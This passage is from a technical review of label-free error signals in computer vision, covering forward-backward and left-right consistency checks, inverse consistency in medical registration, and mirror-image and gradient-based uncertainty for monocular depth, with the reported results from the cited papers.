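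On the same scans, Valindria and colleagues trained a regression to predict the true Dice score from the estimated one, always testing it on a volunteer whose scans it hadn't seen. For the random forest and the small neural network, this correction reduced the average error in all six cases, often by half or more. The single atlas had little room for improvement, and its error rose in two of three cases, at worst from 0.051 to 0.089.

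The improvement for the small neural network is suspiciously large. In one case its average error fell from 0.225 to 0.049 and the correlation rose from 0.756 to 0.961. As a reverse classifier, this network often returned zero for small structures, whether the outline was good or absent, and no function of the estimate alone could tell those cases apart. The regression may also have learned the typical score of each organ. If so, much of the gain came from the labelled examples and little from the check itself, and both methods would need to be compared with a table of average scores per organ.

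Kahl and colleagues compared augmentation with another kind of learned signal, one that predicts disagreement among experts rather than error. A stochastic segmentation network learns from several experts' outlines to produce several plausible outlines of its own. The variation among its outlines matched the experts' disagreement better than any measure from altered copies of the image did. On the two sets of nodules, its correlation with expert disagreement was 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.48 and 0.42 for the average entropy over altered copies. On the street scenes, it was 0.70, compared with 0.26.

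This did not make the stochastic network good at finding failures. On the street scenes, its area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.064 above that of a perfect ordering, compared with 0.050 for the softmax of a single ordinary network. The stochastic network was also less accurate, with a Dice score of 0.65 against 0.72. The labels improved the signal for the quantity the network was trained to reproduce. A developer who wants to catch bad outlines would need different labels, namely outlines with known scores, including realistic bad ones.

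## Matching two images: forward-backward checks in motion, stereo and registration

Reverse classification has to build a new model for every outline it checks. A round-trip check on a program that matches two images takes much less computation, because it only swaps the images and runs the same matcher again. The new matches should undo the original ones.

Researchers use this check in optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames; stereo matching, which estimates depth from images from two side-by-side cameras; and medical registration, which aligns two scans.

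### Adding the forward and backward vectors

A flow vector of (8, 0) means that a pixel moves 8 pixels to the right. To check it, a program follows the vector into the next frame, reads the backward vector at the landing point, and adds the two. If both are correct, the backward vector is (−8, 0) and the sum is zero. Most landing points fall between pixels, so the program interpolates between the nearest backward vectors.

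Small errors are normal, so the check needs a tolerance. Meister, Hur and Roth (2017), in *UnFlow*, let it grow with the motion. With f for the forward vector and b for the backward vector at the landing point, a pixel passes if

|f + b|² < 0.01 (|f|² + |b|²) + 0.5

They kept the constants 0.01 and 0.5 in all their experiments. For a forward vector of (8, 0) and a backward vector of (−6.5, 0), the sum is (1.5, 0) and the squared discrepancy is 2.25. The threshold is 0.01 × (64 + 42.25) + 0.5, or about 1.56, so the pixel fails the check.

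The constant 0.01 multiplies squared lengths, so for fast motion the test accepts a discrepancy of about 14% of the distance moved (the square root of 0.02 is 0.14), not 1%. *Track, Check, Repeat* (Harley, Potdar and colleagues, 2021) used plain lengths with constants of 0.01 and 0.1, which is much stricter. The table gives the largest discrepancy that passes when both vectors have about the same length.

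| Motion (pixels) | Meister and colleagues | Harley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

Meister and colleagues wanted to find points that disappear from view, which usually cause large discrepancies, while Harley and colleagues wanted to discard any vector likely to be wrong. A user would need frames with known motion to turn either threshold into an expected error rate.

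### Points that the other image hides

Kim, Min and colleagues (2022) point out in *Joint Learning of Feature Extraction and Cost Aggregation for Semantic Correspondence* that a pixel can fail the check because its vector is wrong or because the other image doesn't show the point. When something else hides the point, which is called occlusion, even a correct estimate can fail.

Suppose a car moves 20 pixels to the right in front of a stationary wall and covers a wall pixel that was just ahead of it in the first frame. The network estimates that the wall has not moved, so the pixel's forward vector is (0, 0). But its landing point in the second frame shows the car, where the backward vector is (−20, 0). The squared discrepancy is 400 and the threshold of Meister and colleagues is 4.5, so the pixel fails the check even though its estimated motion is correct.

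Meister and colleagues mark every pixel that fails the forward-backward check as occluded. They train a flow network without known motion by comparing each pixel with its match in the next frame. An occluded pixel has no match, so they leave the marked pixels out of the comparison. This also excludes visible pixels whose vectors are badly wrong.

Occlusion also complicates testing whether the forward-backward check detects errors. Motion is harder to estimate at hidden points, so a study that scores all pixels together could find a strong link between discrepancy and error that comes mostly from occlusion. The link might be much weaker among visible pixels, so a fair test would report results for visible and hidden pixels separately.

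*MirrorFlow* (Hur and Roth, 2017) uses another clue to tell occlusion from a wrong match. If a pixel is about to disappear, no backward vector from the next frame should land on it. In the example, the car's backward vectors land on the car's old position, and the vectors from the visible part of the wall land on that same part, so none lands on the pixel the car covers. If a pixel fails the forward-backward check but a backward vector does land on it, a wrong match is more likely than occlusion.

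This clue depends on the same estimated vectors, so it can also be wrong when they are. Hur and Roth therefore estimate the motion in both directions and the hidden areas together, adjusting each to fit the others. They report that this made the flow more accurate, especially in hidden areas.

### Wrong matches that agree

Wrong vectors can also pass the check, because opposite errors cancel. Repeated patterns make this likely. Suppose a fence has identical posts 12 pixels apart and moves 7 pixels to the right. Each post now has a lookalike 5 pixels to the left of its old position, and a matcher biased toward short motions will choose it, giving −5 instead of +7. When the program swaps the frames, the same bias gives +5. The two vectors sum to zero, so the check passes even though the forward vector is 12 pixels off.

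Surfaces without texture cause a similar problem. If a blank wall moves 6 pixels, its interior looks the same in both frames, so a matcher may report no motion in either direction, and the discrepancy is again zero. Many flow programs fill in such areas by assuming that neighbouring pixels move alike, which affects both directions equally. Meister and colleagues also use the same network weights for both directions, so any learned bias affects both.

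Hur and Roth warn that a wrong match can do further damage if it passes the check. Many programs delete the vectors that fail and fill the gaps from the remaining ones, which can spread one undetected error over a whole area.

Wannenwetsch, Keuper and Roth (2017) provide indirect evidence in *ProbFlow* of how much the check misses. They tracked points through 29 videos for as long as the forward and backward vectors agreed, then grouped the tracks into moving objects. When they also ended tracks where the flow was uncertain, the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rose from 78.0% to 80.9%, so some tracks that passed the check had been harming the result.

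A simpler rule, ending tracks where the motion changed sharply between neighbouring pixels, helped almost as much. With a different flow program, it raised the F-measure from 77.6% to 80.3%. It also discarded more points, reducing the share of pixels with tracks from 1.17% to 0.83%, while the uncertainty rule reduced it from 1.34% to 1.18%.

Harley and colleagues use a round trip to check estimates of camera motion. They estimate the motion once from the forward flow and once from the backward flow, then apply both movements to a cloud of three-dimensional points. They accept the estimate if no point ends up more than 25 centimetres from where it started. On KITTI, a collection of road scenes recorded from a moving car, about 80% of estimates passed. They give no error rate for the accepted estimates.

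### The left-right check in stereo

Stereo matching is simpler than optical flow because, once a program has aligned the two pictures, a point's match always lies on the same row. The horizontal shift between the two positions is the disparity, and it is larger for nearer objects:

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / disparity

The left-right check compares the disparity of a pixel in the left picture with the disparity of its match in the right picture. In the notation of Poggi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era*, the score is

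LRC(p) = −|d(p) − dʳ(pʳ)|

where d is the left disparity, dʳ is the right disparity and pʳ is the matched pixel. A left pixel in column 200 with a disparity of 35 lands in column 165 of the right picture. If the right disparity there is also 35, the score is 0, the best possible. If it is 34, the score is −1.

The same discrepancy in pixels can mean very different errors in metres. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, disparities of 35 and 34 pixels correspond to depths of 10.0 and 10.3 metres, while disparities of 5 and 4 pixels correspond to depths of 70 and 87.5 metres. A robot that needs distances would have to convert the discrepancy to metres before using it.

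Most other hand-designed measures use the matching costs. For each pixel, a stereo program calculates a cost for every candidate match, which measures how badly it fits, and picks the candidate with the lowest cost. The peak ratio divides the second-lowest cost by the lowest, counting only candidates that fit better than those next to them. If a fence post has two such candidates with costs of 0.20 and 0.21, the ratio is 1.05, which suggests that the match is ambiguous even if it passes the left-right check. A distinctive brick with costs of 0.10 and 0.80 has a ratio of 8.

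The uniqueness measures detect when several left pixels match the same right pixel, since normally at most one of those matches can be correct. One version only counts the competing matches, while others treat only the match with the lowest matching cost as reliable. These measures find some of the conflicts that a left-right check would find, without needing disparities for the right image.

### Trained confidence measures for stereo

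An early comparison by Hu and Mordohai covered 17 confidence measures and two stereo programs. Poggi, Tosi and Mattoccia (2017), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Confidence Measures in a Machine Learning World*, extended this to 52 measures, or 76 with variants, on three stereo programs. Many of the added measures were error predictors learned with random forests or deep networks. All the measures were tested on the same programs, so differences between measures did not come from differences in the disparities.

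The 2021 evaluation used photographs from the KITTI 2012, KITTI 2015, Middlebury 2014 and ETH3D collections, as well as computer-generated driving scenes. It was also the first to test all these measures on the output of a modern deep stereo network, GANet. Poggi and colleagues regard recent trained networks as the state of the art in stereo confidence. They say researchers moved to trained combinations because no hand-designed measure is reliably best for every dataset and stereo program.

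But a learned measure depends on its training data, so Poggi and colleagues also trained the measures on one kind of scene, such as computer-generated streets, and tested them on others, such as real photographs. They stress both the strengths and the limitations of the learned measures.

The left-right check needs no training of its own, which helps when labelled scenes are scarce. It can still miss errors on unfamiliar scenes if the stereo program is a neural network, because the network may make the same mistake in both directions.

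### Using the discrepancy as an input

A developer can also give the round-trip discrepancy to a learned error predictor. In *Even More Confident predictions with deep machine-learning* (2017), Poggi, Tosi and Mattoccia feed a network a stack of maps, each showing one confidence measure's score at every pixel. Trained on a small set of images, the network outperformed random forests that combined such measures. Other stereo networks take the left and right disparity maps directly and can learn to compare them.

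In *Learning to predict stereo reliability enforcing local consistency of confidence maps*, Poggi and Mattoccia (2017) train a network to improve an existing confidence map. They assume that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar reliability, so a high-confidence pixel surrounded by low-confidence ones is somewhat suspect. They tested the method on 23 confidence measures, including five of the best that use machine learning.

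In *Learning Energy Based Inpainting for Optical Flow*, Vogel, Knöbelreiter and Pock (2018) use a small network with four inputs per pixel: the probability of the chosen match, the forward-backward distance, the landing point's distance from the image edge, and the matching cost after a fine adjustment. They argue that each input adds some independent information. Four invented pixels illustrate this for three of the inputs.

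| Pixel | Forward-backward distance | Probability of the match | Distance from image edge | Vector correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive brick | 0.2 | 0.90 | 150 | yes |
| Fence post | 0.1 | 0.45 | 150 | no |
| Wall that a car will cover | 20 | 0.60 | 150 | yes |
| Point leaving the picture | 15 | 0.20 | 0 | no |

The fence post would rank as the most reliable of the four by forward-backward distance alone. A trained network could learn to give less weight to a small distance when the match probability is low. It could also learn that distances are often large near the edge of the image.

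Vogel and colleagues' system keeps the vectors at a few well-chosen pixels and fills in the rest, and they train the confidence network to make that final result accurate. The network's score is therefore not simply a probability of error, since a correct vector can get a low score if the system doesn't need it. In their example, confident pixels were rare and mostly lay close to the edges of objects, but not right on them.

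### Learned measures and their labels

Wannenwetsch and colleagues found that a trained measure of flow confidence had little advantage over the local energy, a simple, untrained measure of how badly a flow vector fits the images and the neighbouring vectors. The trained measure was a classifier that used the images and the flow to predict whether the error at a pixel was below a threshold. Their own method estimates a range of plausible vectors at each pixel and uses the width of that range as the uncertainty.

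| Signal | Rank correlation, Middlebury | Rank correlation, Sintel | Area under sparsification curve, Sintel (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local energy | 0.303 | 0.434 | 0.470 |
| Trained classifier | 0.324 | 0.451 | 0.474 |
| ProbFlow | 0.374 | 0.563 | 0.398 |
| True error | 1 | 1 | 0.182 |

Middlebury is a small set of image pairs, and Sintel comes from an animated film. Wannenwetsch and colleagues tuned their method on frames with known motion, partly to make its uncertainty more useful, so its lead also depended on labels. This comparison did not include the forward-backward distance, so it doesn't show whether a trained classifier would outperform that check.

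*Learning confidence measures in the wild* (Tosi, Poggi and colleagues, 2017) trains stereo confidence networks without measured depths, using a pool of existing confidence measures to label disparities as right or wrong automatically. This makes it much easier to train on new kinds of scenes. Unlike measured depths, though, these labels can repeat the errors of the existing measures. If every measure in the pool gives high confidence to a false match on a fence, the match will be labelled correct, and the trained network may learn to trust the same mistake.

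### Inverse consistency in medical scans

Registration finds where each point in one scan lies in another. It produces a field of displacement vectors, usually in three dimensions. Surgeons may need it to compare a brain scan from before an operation with one taken afterwards, when the tissue has moved and part of it is gone.

The forward-backward discrepancy is called the inverse consistency error here. Mok and Chung (2022), in *Unsupervised Deformable Image Registration with Absent Correspondences*, define it at a point x as

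δ(x) = |u(x) + v(x + u(x))|

where u is the displacement from the first scan to the second and v is the displacement back. If u is (3, 1, 0) millimetres and v at the landing point is (−2, −1, 0.5), the sum is (1, 0, 0.5) and the error is about 1.1 millimetres. Some authors square the distance and halve it, which gives 0.625 for this point.

The medical equivalent of occlusion is missing tissue, which a surgeon may have removed. Mok and Chung use the forward-backward check to find these regions. They average the discrepancy over a cube of 9 × 9 × 9 voxels around each voxel, and flag the voxel if this average exceeds the average over the brain by more than a small constant. They note that a large discrepancy, as with optical flow, may mean either that the tissue has no counterpart or that the displacement is wrong.

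Their threshold rises with the average discrepancy in a scan, so the program may flag nothing if the registration is equally bad everywhere. A fixed limit in millimetres would catch this case, although it would also flag more points in scans with large but ordinary deformations.

### Comparison with landmarks

To measure registration error directly, experts mark the same anatomical points in both scans. The landmark error is the distance between where the registration puts a point and where the expert marked it. Mok and Chung had 140 pairs of brain scans with 6 to 50 landmarks each. Within 30 millimetres of the tumour, the network they built on had an average landmark error of 3.73 millimetres, and their method reduced it to 3.31. Farther away, their method reduced the error by 0.17 millimetres to 1.91.

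These results show that the method aligned scans better. Mok and Chung did not test whether landmarks with a larger inverse consistency error also had a larger landmark error, which a user of the warning signal would need to know.

*Reliability-Aware CT-MRI Registration* (Albzour, 2026) scores the reliability of alignments between CT and MRI scans. The score combines inverse consistency with the improvement in image similarity, the overlap of the body outlines, and how much the result varies over ten runs with different random samples of pixels. It sorts each registration into green (accept), yellow (review) or red (repeat). On 90 pairs of slices from 18 patients, the more flexible of two alignment methods got a green rating for 44% of the pairs.

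The green registrations did better than the full set on every quality measure. Some of this improvement is expected because image similarity and overlap raise the score. Overlap also influenced the ratings more than any other part of the score, so the result provides little information about inverse consistency. Albzour does not compare the ratings with landmarks and describes inverse consistency as an internal check rather than a measure of accuracy on its own.

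Albzour also measures round-trip error in brightness instead of distance, by moving the CT image forward and back and averaging the change in pixel values. This can miss large errors in uniform tissue, because a point in the liver that returns five millimetres from where it started may have almost the same brightness as before. It can also give false alarms, because repeated interpolation blurs the image even when the alignment is right.

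### A different signal: Gaussian-process uncertainty

In *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?*, Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019) compared an uncertainty signal with landmark errors. Their registration program finds matching features in two ultrasound scans and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method of interpolation, to estimate the displacements in between. The Gaussian process also gives a variance at every point, and they used this variance as the uncertainty signal, not a round-trip check.

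On 23 pairs of scans from patients with brain tumours, the average rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.29 for landmarks that experts marked and 0.40 for landmarks that a program found. Luo and colleagues call this weak to moderate and doubt that surgeons could rely on it. When they compared small blocks of tissue instead of single points, using differences in image brightness as the error, the correlations were consistently low.

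The formula for the variance helps to explain the weak link:

variance at the new point = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here k₀ is the variance before any matches are known, K describes how close the matched features are to one another, and k describes how close they are to the new point. The formula doesn't include the measured displacements, so with the kernel fixed, changing a feature's displacement from a correct 2 millimetres to a false 20 would not change the variance. The variance mainly measures distance from the nearest matched features. Luo and colleagues point out that a landmark far from any feature has high uncertainty but may have a small error if the tissue there has hardly moved.

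A round trip depends on the estimated displacements, so a false match can increase its discrepancy. The correlations of 0.29 and 0.40 therefore aren't an estimate of how well inverse consistency works.

### When training rewards agreement

Many matching programs now minimise the forward-backward discrepancy as part of their objective. Meister and colleagues penalise it at every pixel they consider visible, and Mok and Chung do the same for voxels with a counterpart in the other image. Hur and Roth include it when fitting each image pair. This can improve accuracy, but it also makes a small discrepancy weaker evidence that a match is right.

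A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that, without the penalty, the forward vector at some pixel would be off by a₀ and the backward vector by b₀. The program now chooses errors a and b that minimise

(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)² + λ(a + b)²

The last term penalises the discrepancy, and λ sets its weight. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

a − a₀ + λ(a + b) = 0 and b − b₀ + λ(a + b) = 0

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

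a + b = (a₀ + b₀) / (1 + 2λ) and a − b = a₀ − b₀

The penalty shrinks the sum of the errors, which the check can detect, but leaves their difference unchanged. With λ = 4.5, that sum falls to a tenth of its original size.

| Errors without the penalty (forward, backward) | Discrepancy | Errors with the penalty | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 4 | 1.2, −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | −1.8, 2.2 | 0.4 |
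| 3, −3 | 0 | 3, −3 | 0 |

With a forward error of 3 pixels and a backward error of 1, the penalty reduces the forward error to 1.2, but the discrepancy falls much more, from 4 to 0.4. With errors of 0 and 4, the penalty makes a correct forward vector wrong by 1.8 pixels. In both cases the discrepancy is now small enough to pass the test from *UnFlow*. With errors of 3 and −3, the discrepancy was already zero, so the penalty changes nothing.

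In real training, a network must use the same weights for every image and cannot adjust each pixel separately, so its forward and backward vectors may still disagree on unfamiliar images. A large discrepancy is then a useful warning. Both groups also leave points they consider hidden out of the discrepancy penalty, so the discrepancy can stay large there. They add a separate penalty for each such point to keep the network from marking every point as hidden.

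A developer who wants to use the discrepancy as a warning should therefore test it on labelled pairs with the final trained network. A threshold chosen for an earlier version may be far too lenient.

Some registration methods guarantee that the forward and backward transformations agree. Öfverstedt, Lindblad and Sladoje (2020), in *INSPIRE*, cite SyN, a widely used method whose transformations are reversible by construction. In such methods, the backward transformation undoes the forward one even if both match the wrong tissue, so the discrepancy is zero apart from rounding and interpolation and cannot separate good alignments from bad ones. Their own method uses deformations that generally have no exact inverse, so they penalise the inconsistency instead.

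## Depth from a single image: mirror-image variance against learned uncertainty

A stereo program can check its left and right estimates against each other, but a network that estimates depth from one photograph has no second view. The network relies on cues learned in training, such as perspective and the usual size of cars, because geometry alone can't distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away when both produce the same picture. A user can still create a second input by mirroring the photograph, and comparing the two results is about the simplest form of augmentation variance.

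### Predicting depth twice

The program runs the network on the photograph and on its mirror image, then flips the second result back so that both values for a pixel line up. It uses the average as the final depth and the difference as the warning signal:

u = |d − d′|

Here d is the depth predicted from the original image, d′ is the flipped-back depth from the mirror image, and u = |d − d′| is the difference between them. The variance of the two predictions is u²/4, so ranking pixels by either the difference or the variance gives the same order. If the predictions are 10.4 and 9.6 metres, the average is 10.0, the difference is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

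If the original prediction is off by *a* and the mirrored one by *b*, the signal is the size of *a* − *b*, while the error of the average is the size of (*a* + *b*)/2.

| Error, original (m) | Error, mirrored (m) | Difference | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| +2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| +3 | +1 | 2 | 2 |

A forward-backward check misses opposite errors because they cancel. Comparing the predictions from an image and its mirror image misses equal errors instead, and it gives a false alarm when the errors are opposite, because averaging the two predictions has already removed them. The mirror difference is useful only if both predictions tend to be badly wrong at the pixels where they differ most.

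Some networks output depth and others inverse depth (one divided by the distance), and this also affects which points look unreliable. Suppose the two predictions are 10 and 11 metres for a nearby point, and 60 and 66 metres for a distant one. The depths differ by 1 metre at the nearby point and 6 metres at the distant one, so the distant point looks less reliable. If the network outputs inverse depth instead, the differences are 0.0091 and 0.0015 per metre, and the nearby point looks less reliable.

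### Learning uncertainty without measured depths

Measured depths are expensive to collect, so many developers train depth networks without them. The training program takes two images of a scene and uses the predicted depth, together with the camera's movement between the images, to reconstruct one image from the pixels of the other. The loss F measures how badly the reconstruction fits:

F = 0.85 × (1 − SSIM) / 2 + 0.15 × |reconstruction − image|

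SSIM, or structural similarity, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. The second image can come from a stereo rig, whose calibration gives the relative position of the two cameras. It can also be another frame of a video, but then the system has to learn the camera's movement as well as the depth.

Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) compared the mirror difference with ten other signals in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*. They trained one network design, Monodepth2, on KITTI road scenes, using video, stereo pairs or both.

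Some of the signals measure the spread of eight outputs. For dropout, the program runs one network eight times. For the ensemble, Poggi and colleagues trained eight networks, each on a random quarter of the training images. They also tried an ensemble of eight snapshots from a single training run, which took less computation to train.

Other signals are extra outputs that the network learns. A standard error predictor would train on measured errors, which this setting lacks, so these outputs need a substitute. Learned reprojection trains an output to predict F itself, on the assumption that a poor reconstruction usually means a wrong depth. The learned variance output u changes the training loss to

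F/u + log u

As in the recipe for measured errors, u settles near the typical miss, which here is the mismatch F.

Self-teaching, which Poggi and colleagues proposed, takes two rounds of training. A teacher network learns from image reconstruction in the usual way. A student network of the same design then learns from the teacher's depth t and never uses the reconstruction. It outputs a depth m and an uncertainty s, and training minimises

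|m − t|/s + log s

This makes s large where the student can't reproduce the teacher's depth, which should happen where the teacher's output is erratic. If the teacher makes a consistent error, such as always placing a shop window too far back, the student can learn the same error and assign it a low uncertainty.

### The 2020 results

Poggi and colleagues used laser measurements of the true depth only for testing. They removed 2% of the pixels at a time from each test image and calculated the sparsification error for several kinds of depth error. The table shows the sparsification error, where lower is better, for relative error (the error divided by the true depth) and for root mean square error in metres, which gives extra weight to large errors.

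| Signal (2020 results) | Trained on video: relative / metres | Trained on stereo pairs: relative / metres | Trained on both: relative / metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror difference | 0.044 / 2.86 | 0.036 / 2.52 | 0.036 / 2.50 |
| Dropout | 0.065 / 2.57 | 0.103 / 6.16 | 0.103 / 7.11 |
| Ensemble | 0.058 / 3.98 | 0.028 / 2.29 | 0.028 / 2.27 |
| Snapshots | 0.059 / 3.98 | 0.028 / 2.25 | 0.029 / 2.25 |
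| Learned reprojection | 0.051 / 2.97 | 0.040 / 2.28 | 0.046 / 2.66 |
| Learned variance | 0.039 / 2.56 | 0.022 / 0.94 | 0.028 / 1.71 |
| Self-teaching | 0.030 / 2.01 | 0.022 / 1.68 | 0.022 / 1.65 |
| Ensemble with learned variance | 0.038 / 2.45 | 0.020 / 0.81 | 0.030 / 1.96 |
| Ensemble with self-teaching | 0.029 / 1.92 | 0.023 / 1.65 | 0.023 / 1.69 |

The mirror difference carried some information in every case. Poggi and colleagues also report each signal's gain over removing pixels at random. Adding this gain to the sparsification error gives the largest gain possible, so each gain can be given as a percentage of it. For relative error, the mirror difference achieved 21% of the possible gain with video training, compared with 46% for the best single learned output. The figures were 36% and 62% with stereo pairs, and 33% and 60% with both.

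Averaging the two predictions also made the depth estimates slightly more accurate. The root mean square error fell from 3.94 to 3.84 metres for the network trained on video and from 3.94 to 3.78 metres for the one trained on stereo pairs.

Several of the methods change the network, so the signals are not all tested on the same errors. With stereo training, dropout raised the average relative error from 0.085 to 0.129, so its poor sparsification result partly reflects a much worse depth map. Self-teaching achieved its better ranking while also making the depth slightly more accurate than ordinary training did.

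### How errors in the camera's motion change the ranking

Learned variance did best with stereo pairs, while self-teaching did best with video. According to Poggi and colleagues, this is because reconstructing a video frame depends on estimates of both depth and the camera's movement, and either can be wrong. The mismatch F doesn't show which one is.

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and the system's estimate of its rotation is off by a tenth of a degree. The reconstruction then shifts by about 1.2 pixels even if every depth is correct. This shift causes a large mismatch on a brick wall but almost none on a blank one. The learned variance output, which follows F, would mark the brick wall as uncertain although its depth is correct.

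A stereo rig's calibration removes this source of error, so a mismatch is better evidence about depth. Self-teaching also removes it, because the student compares one depth with another and never uses the camera's movement. The results for combined training fit this explanation. When Poggi and colleagues added video to the stereo pairs, the sparsification error of learned variance rose from 0.94 to 1.71 metres, while the error for self-teaching hardly changed.

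Training on video causes a separate problem for ensembles. Video from a single moving camera doesn't reveal the absolute scale of a scene, because a model town filmed by a slow camera looks like a real town filmed by a fast one. Two networks can therefore predict the same shape for a street at different scales. If one places two cars at 10 and 40 metres and the other places them at 11 and 44, the spread reflects the difference in scale and is little help in finding which car's position is wrong. Poggi and colleagues suspect that this is why ensembles trained on video did no better than random removal. The mirror difference avoids the problem because one network makes both predictions. This probably explains why it beat the ensembles on video but lost to them when stereo pairs fixed the scale.

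### Using the mirror difference to compute gradients

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, found a way to get more information about uncertainty from the mirrored photograph without any training. Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, extended the method and compared it with many of the signals from 2020.

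Their program treats the flipped-back depth r as if it were the true depth and computes the loss (d − r)² at each pixel. It then works backwards through the later layers of the network and calculates how much this loss would change if each internal feature changed slightly. For one feature a and one pixel, the chain rule gives

gradient = 2(d − r) × (change in d per unit change in a)

The gradient is therefore the mirror difference multiplied by the depth's sensitivity to that feature. This multiplication can change the ranking, as in the following example with two invented pixels.

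| Pixel | d − r | Sensitivity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car door | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edge of a shadow | 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 |

The mirror difference ranks the car door as less reliable, and the gradient ranks the shadow's edge as less reliable. In a real network each feature affects many neighbouring pixels, so the program adds up the contributions from those pixels. It keeps the largest gradient among the features at each location, enlarges the result to the size of the photograph and rescales it to values from 0 to 1.

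Hornauer and colleagues tested this on the KITTI scenes with Monodepth2 and MonoViT, a newer transformer network. They also trained Monodepth2 with measured depths on NYU, a collection of indoor photographs. "Wider variance" in the table is the variance over five predictions, one each for the original image and its mirrored, greyscale, rotated and noisy copies. The figures are sparsification errors in metres.

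| Network and training | Mirror difference | Wider variance | Learned variance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, video | 2.87 | 3.58 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Monodepth2, stereo pairs | 2.52 | 3.64 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| MonoViT, video | 2.68 | 3.75 | 2.26 | 0.66 |
| MonoViT, stereo pairs | 2.45 | 3.77 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Monodepth2, indoor, measured depths | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The mirror difference on its own mostly had a high sparsification error. On the road scenes, the gradients reduced this error by roughly three quarters or more. They also improved on self-teaching. When Hornauer and colleagues applied the method to the self-taught network trained on video, the error fell from 2.01 metres to 0.49.

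The gradients' advantage is smaller for relative error. With Monodepth2 trained on video, the gradients scored 0.029 and the mirror difference 0.044. With MonoViT trained on stereo pairs, learned variance did better, scoring 0.022 against 0.028 for the gradients. Part of the gradients' large advantage for error in metres may come from distance alone, since these errors tend to be larger for distant points and any score that rises with distance would benefit. Ranking pixels by predicted depth would be a simple test of this, but neither the 2020 nor the 2025 comparison includes it.

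On the indoor photographs, the gap between gradients and the mirror difference nearly closed, with relative scores of 0.062 and 0.067. Learned variance scored 0.056 there because it could be trained on the actual errors, using measured depths.

Adding more kinds of copies made augmentation variance a worse signal of unreliable predictions on the road scenes. One likely reason is that the networks had not been trained on some of the alterations, such as rotation, so some of the spread came from the alterations themselves. The indoor network had been trained on rotated images, and its variance across the larger set of copies did slightly better than the mirror difference.

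The choice of alteration hardly affected the gradients' score on Monodepth2 trained on video, which was 0.533 metres with the mirror image, 0.531 with a grey copy and 0.591 with added noise. Much of the useful information therefore seems to come from the network's sensitivity, and less from how it responds to a particular alteration. But the reference depth still matters. When Hornauer and colleagues used the measured depth as r on the indoor photographs, the relative score fell from 0.062 to 0.020, which roughly indicates how much error the mirrored prediction fails to expose. If both predictions are wrong by the same amount, d − r is zero and so is the gradient, however sensitive the network is.

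Rescaling each photograph's gradients to run from 0 to 1 also limits their use. The least reliable pixel gets a score of 1 whether its depth is off by 20 centimetres or 20 metres, so the scores can't show which photographs have worse predictions. The sparsification test doesn't penalise this, because it ranks pixels within one image at a time.

One ordinary pass through Monodepth2 took 5.9 milliseconds. The mirror difference took 11.8, the gradients 18.8, the wider variance 29.5 and an ensemble of eight 47.1. For someone with a trained network and no labels, the gradients therefore seem worth the extra 7 milliseconds over the mirror difference, if the software allows access to the internal features.

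### Scenes with two readings

A poster of a corridor and a real corridor can produce the same photograph, but a robot that drove forward would hit the poster. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases, where a flat or transparent surface shows a scene that seems to lie behind it. The paper tests twelve published depth networks on 404 photographs of printed sheets, posters and monitors.

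A network counts as fooled if its median relative error inside the marked sheet or screen is larger than its median relative error outside. There is no fixed tolerance, so a network with a 2% error on a poster and 1% elsewhere counts as fooled, while one with errors of 20% and 25% does not. On average, the networks were fooled on 33.4% of the photographs. The rate was 59% for posters, 47% for printed sheets and about 12% for monitors.

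Karim and colleagues trained a failure classifier to predict this label with gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs include the texture and size of the marked region, the network's own confidence, the disagreement between augmented copies, and the gap between the predicted depth and a flat plane fitted to it. Some inputs also require a second photograph from a stereo camera. The table gives the AUROC of the classifier and of its strongest single input, the gap from the plane.

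| Kept out of training | Tested on | Classifier | Gap from a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | all photographs | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Network and its test images | all photographs | 0.870 | – |
| Network and its test scenes | all photographs | 0.859 | – |
| Network and its test scenes | all except monitors within a larger view | 0.802 | – |
| Scenes | printed sheets | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Scenes | posters | 0.69–0.72 | 0.63 |

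Much of the score of 0.859 for unseen networks and scenes comes from telling the categories apart. Given the failure rates above, a classifier using only the category of each photograph would already reach an AUROC of about 0.76. The scores of about 0.70 within a category are a better guide to how well the method would distinguish misleading posters from other posters.

Karim and colleagues also trained a separate predictor on the internal features of one small network, Depth Anything V2 Small, leaving out the monitors within a larger view. The predictor's AUROC was 0.863. Keeping only the 70% of inputs it was most confident about lowered the failure rate from 35.0% to 18.7%. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would set aside 300, including about 219 failures, and keep 700, including about 131 failures. A perfect ranking would leave 50 failures among the 700.

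### Why agreement fails on a poster

Karim and colleagues compared the classifier with two label-free signals based on disagreement. The first was the difference, inside the marked region, between the network's depth maps for the left and right photographs of a stereo pair. Its AUROC was 0.62 on printed sheets and 0.56 on posters. The second was the spread among all twelve networks, which scored 0.62 and 0.60. Both signals were only a little better than chance. The researchers did not report a separate score for disagreement between augmented copies, so the study does not directly measure how well the mirror difference would perform.

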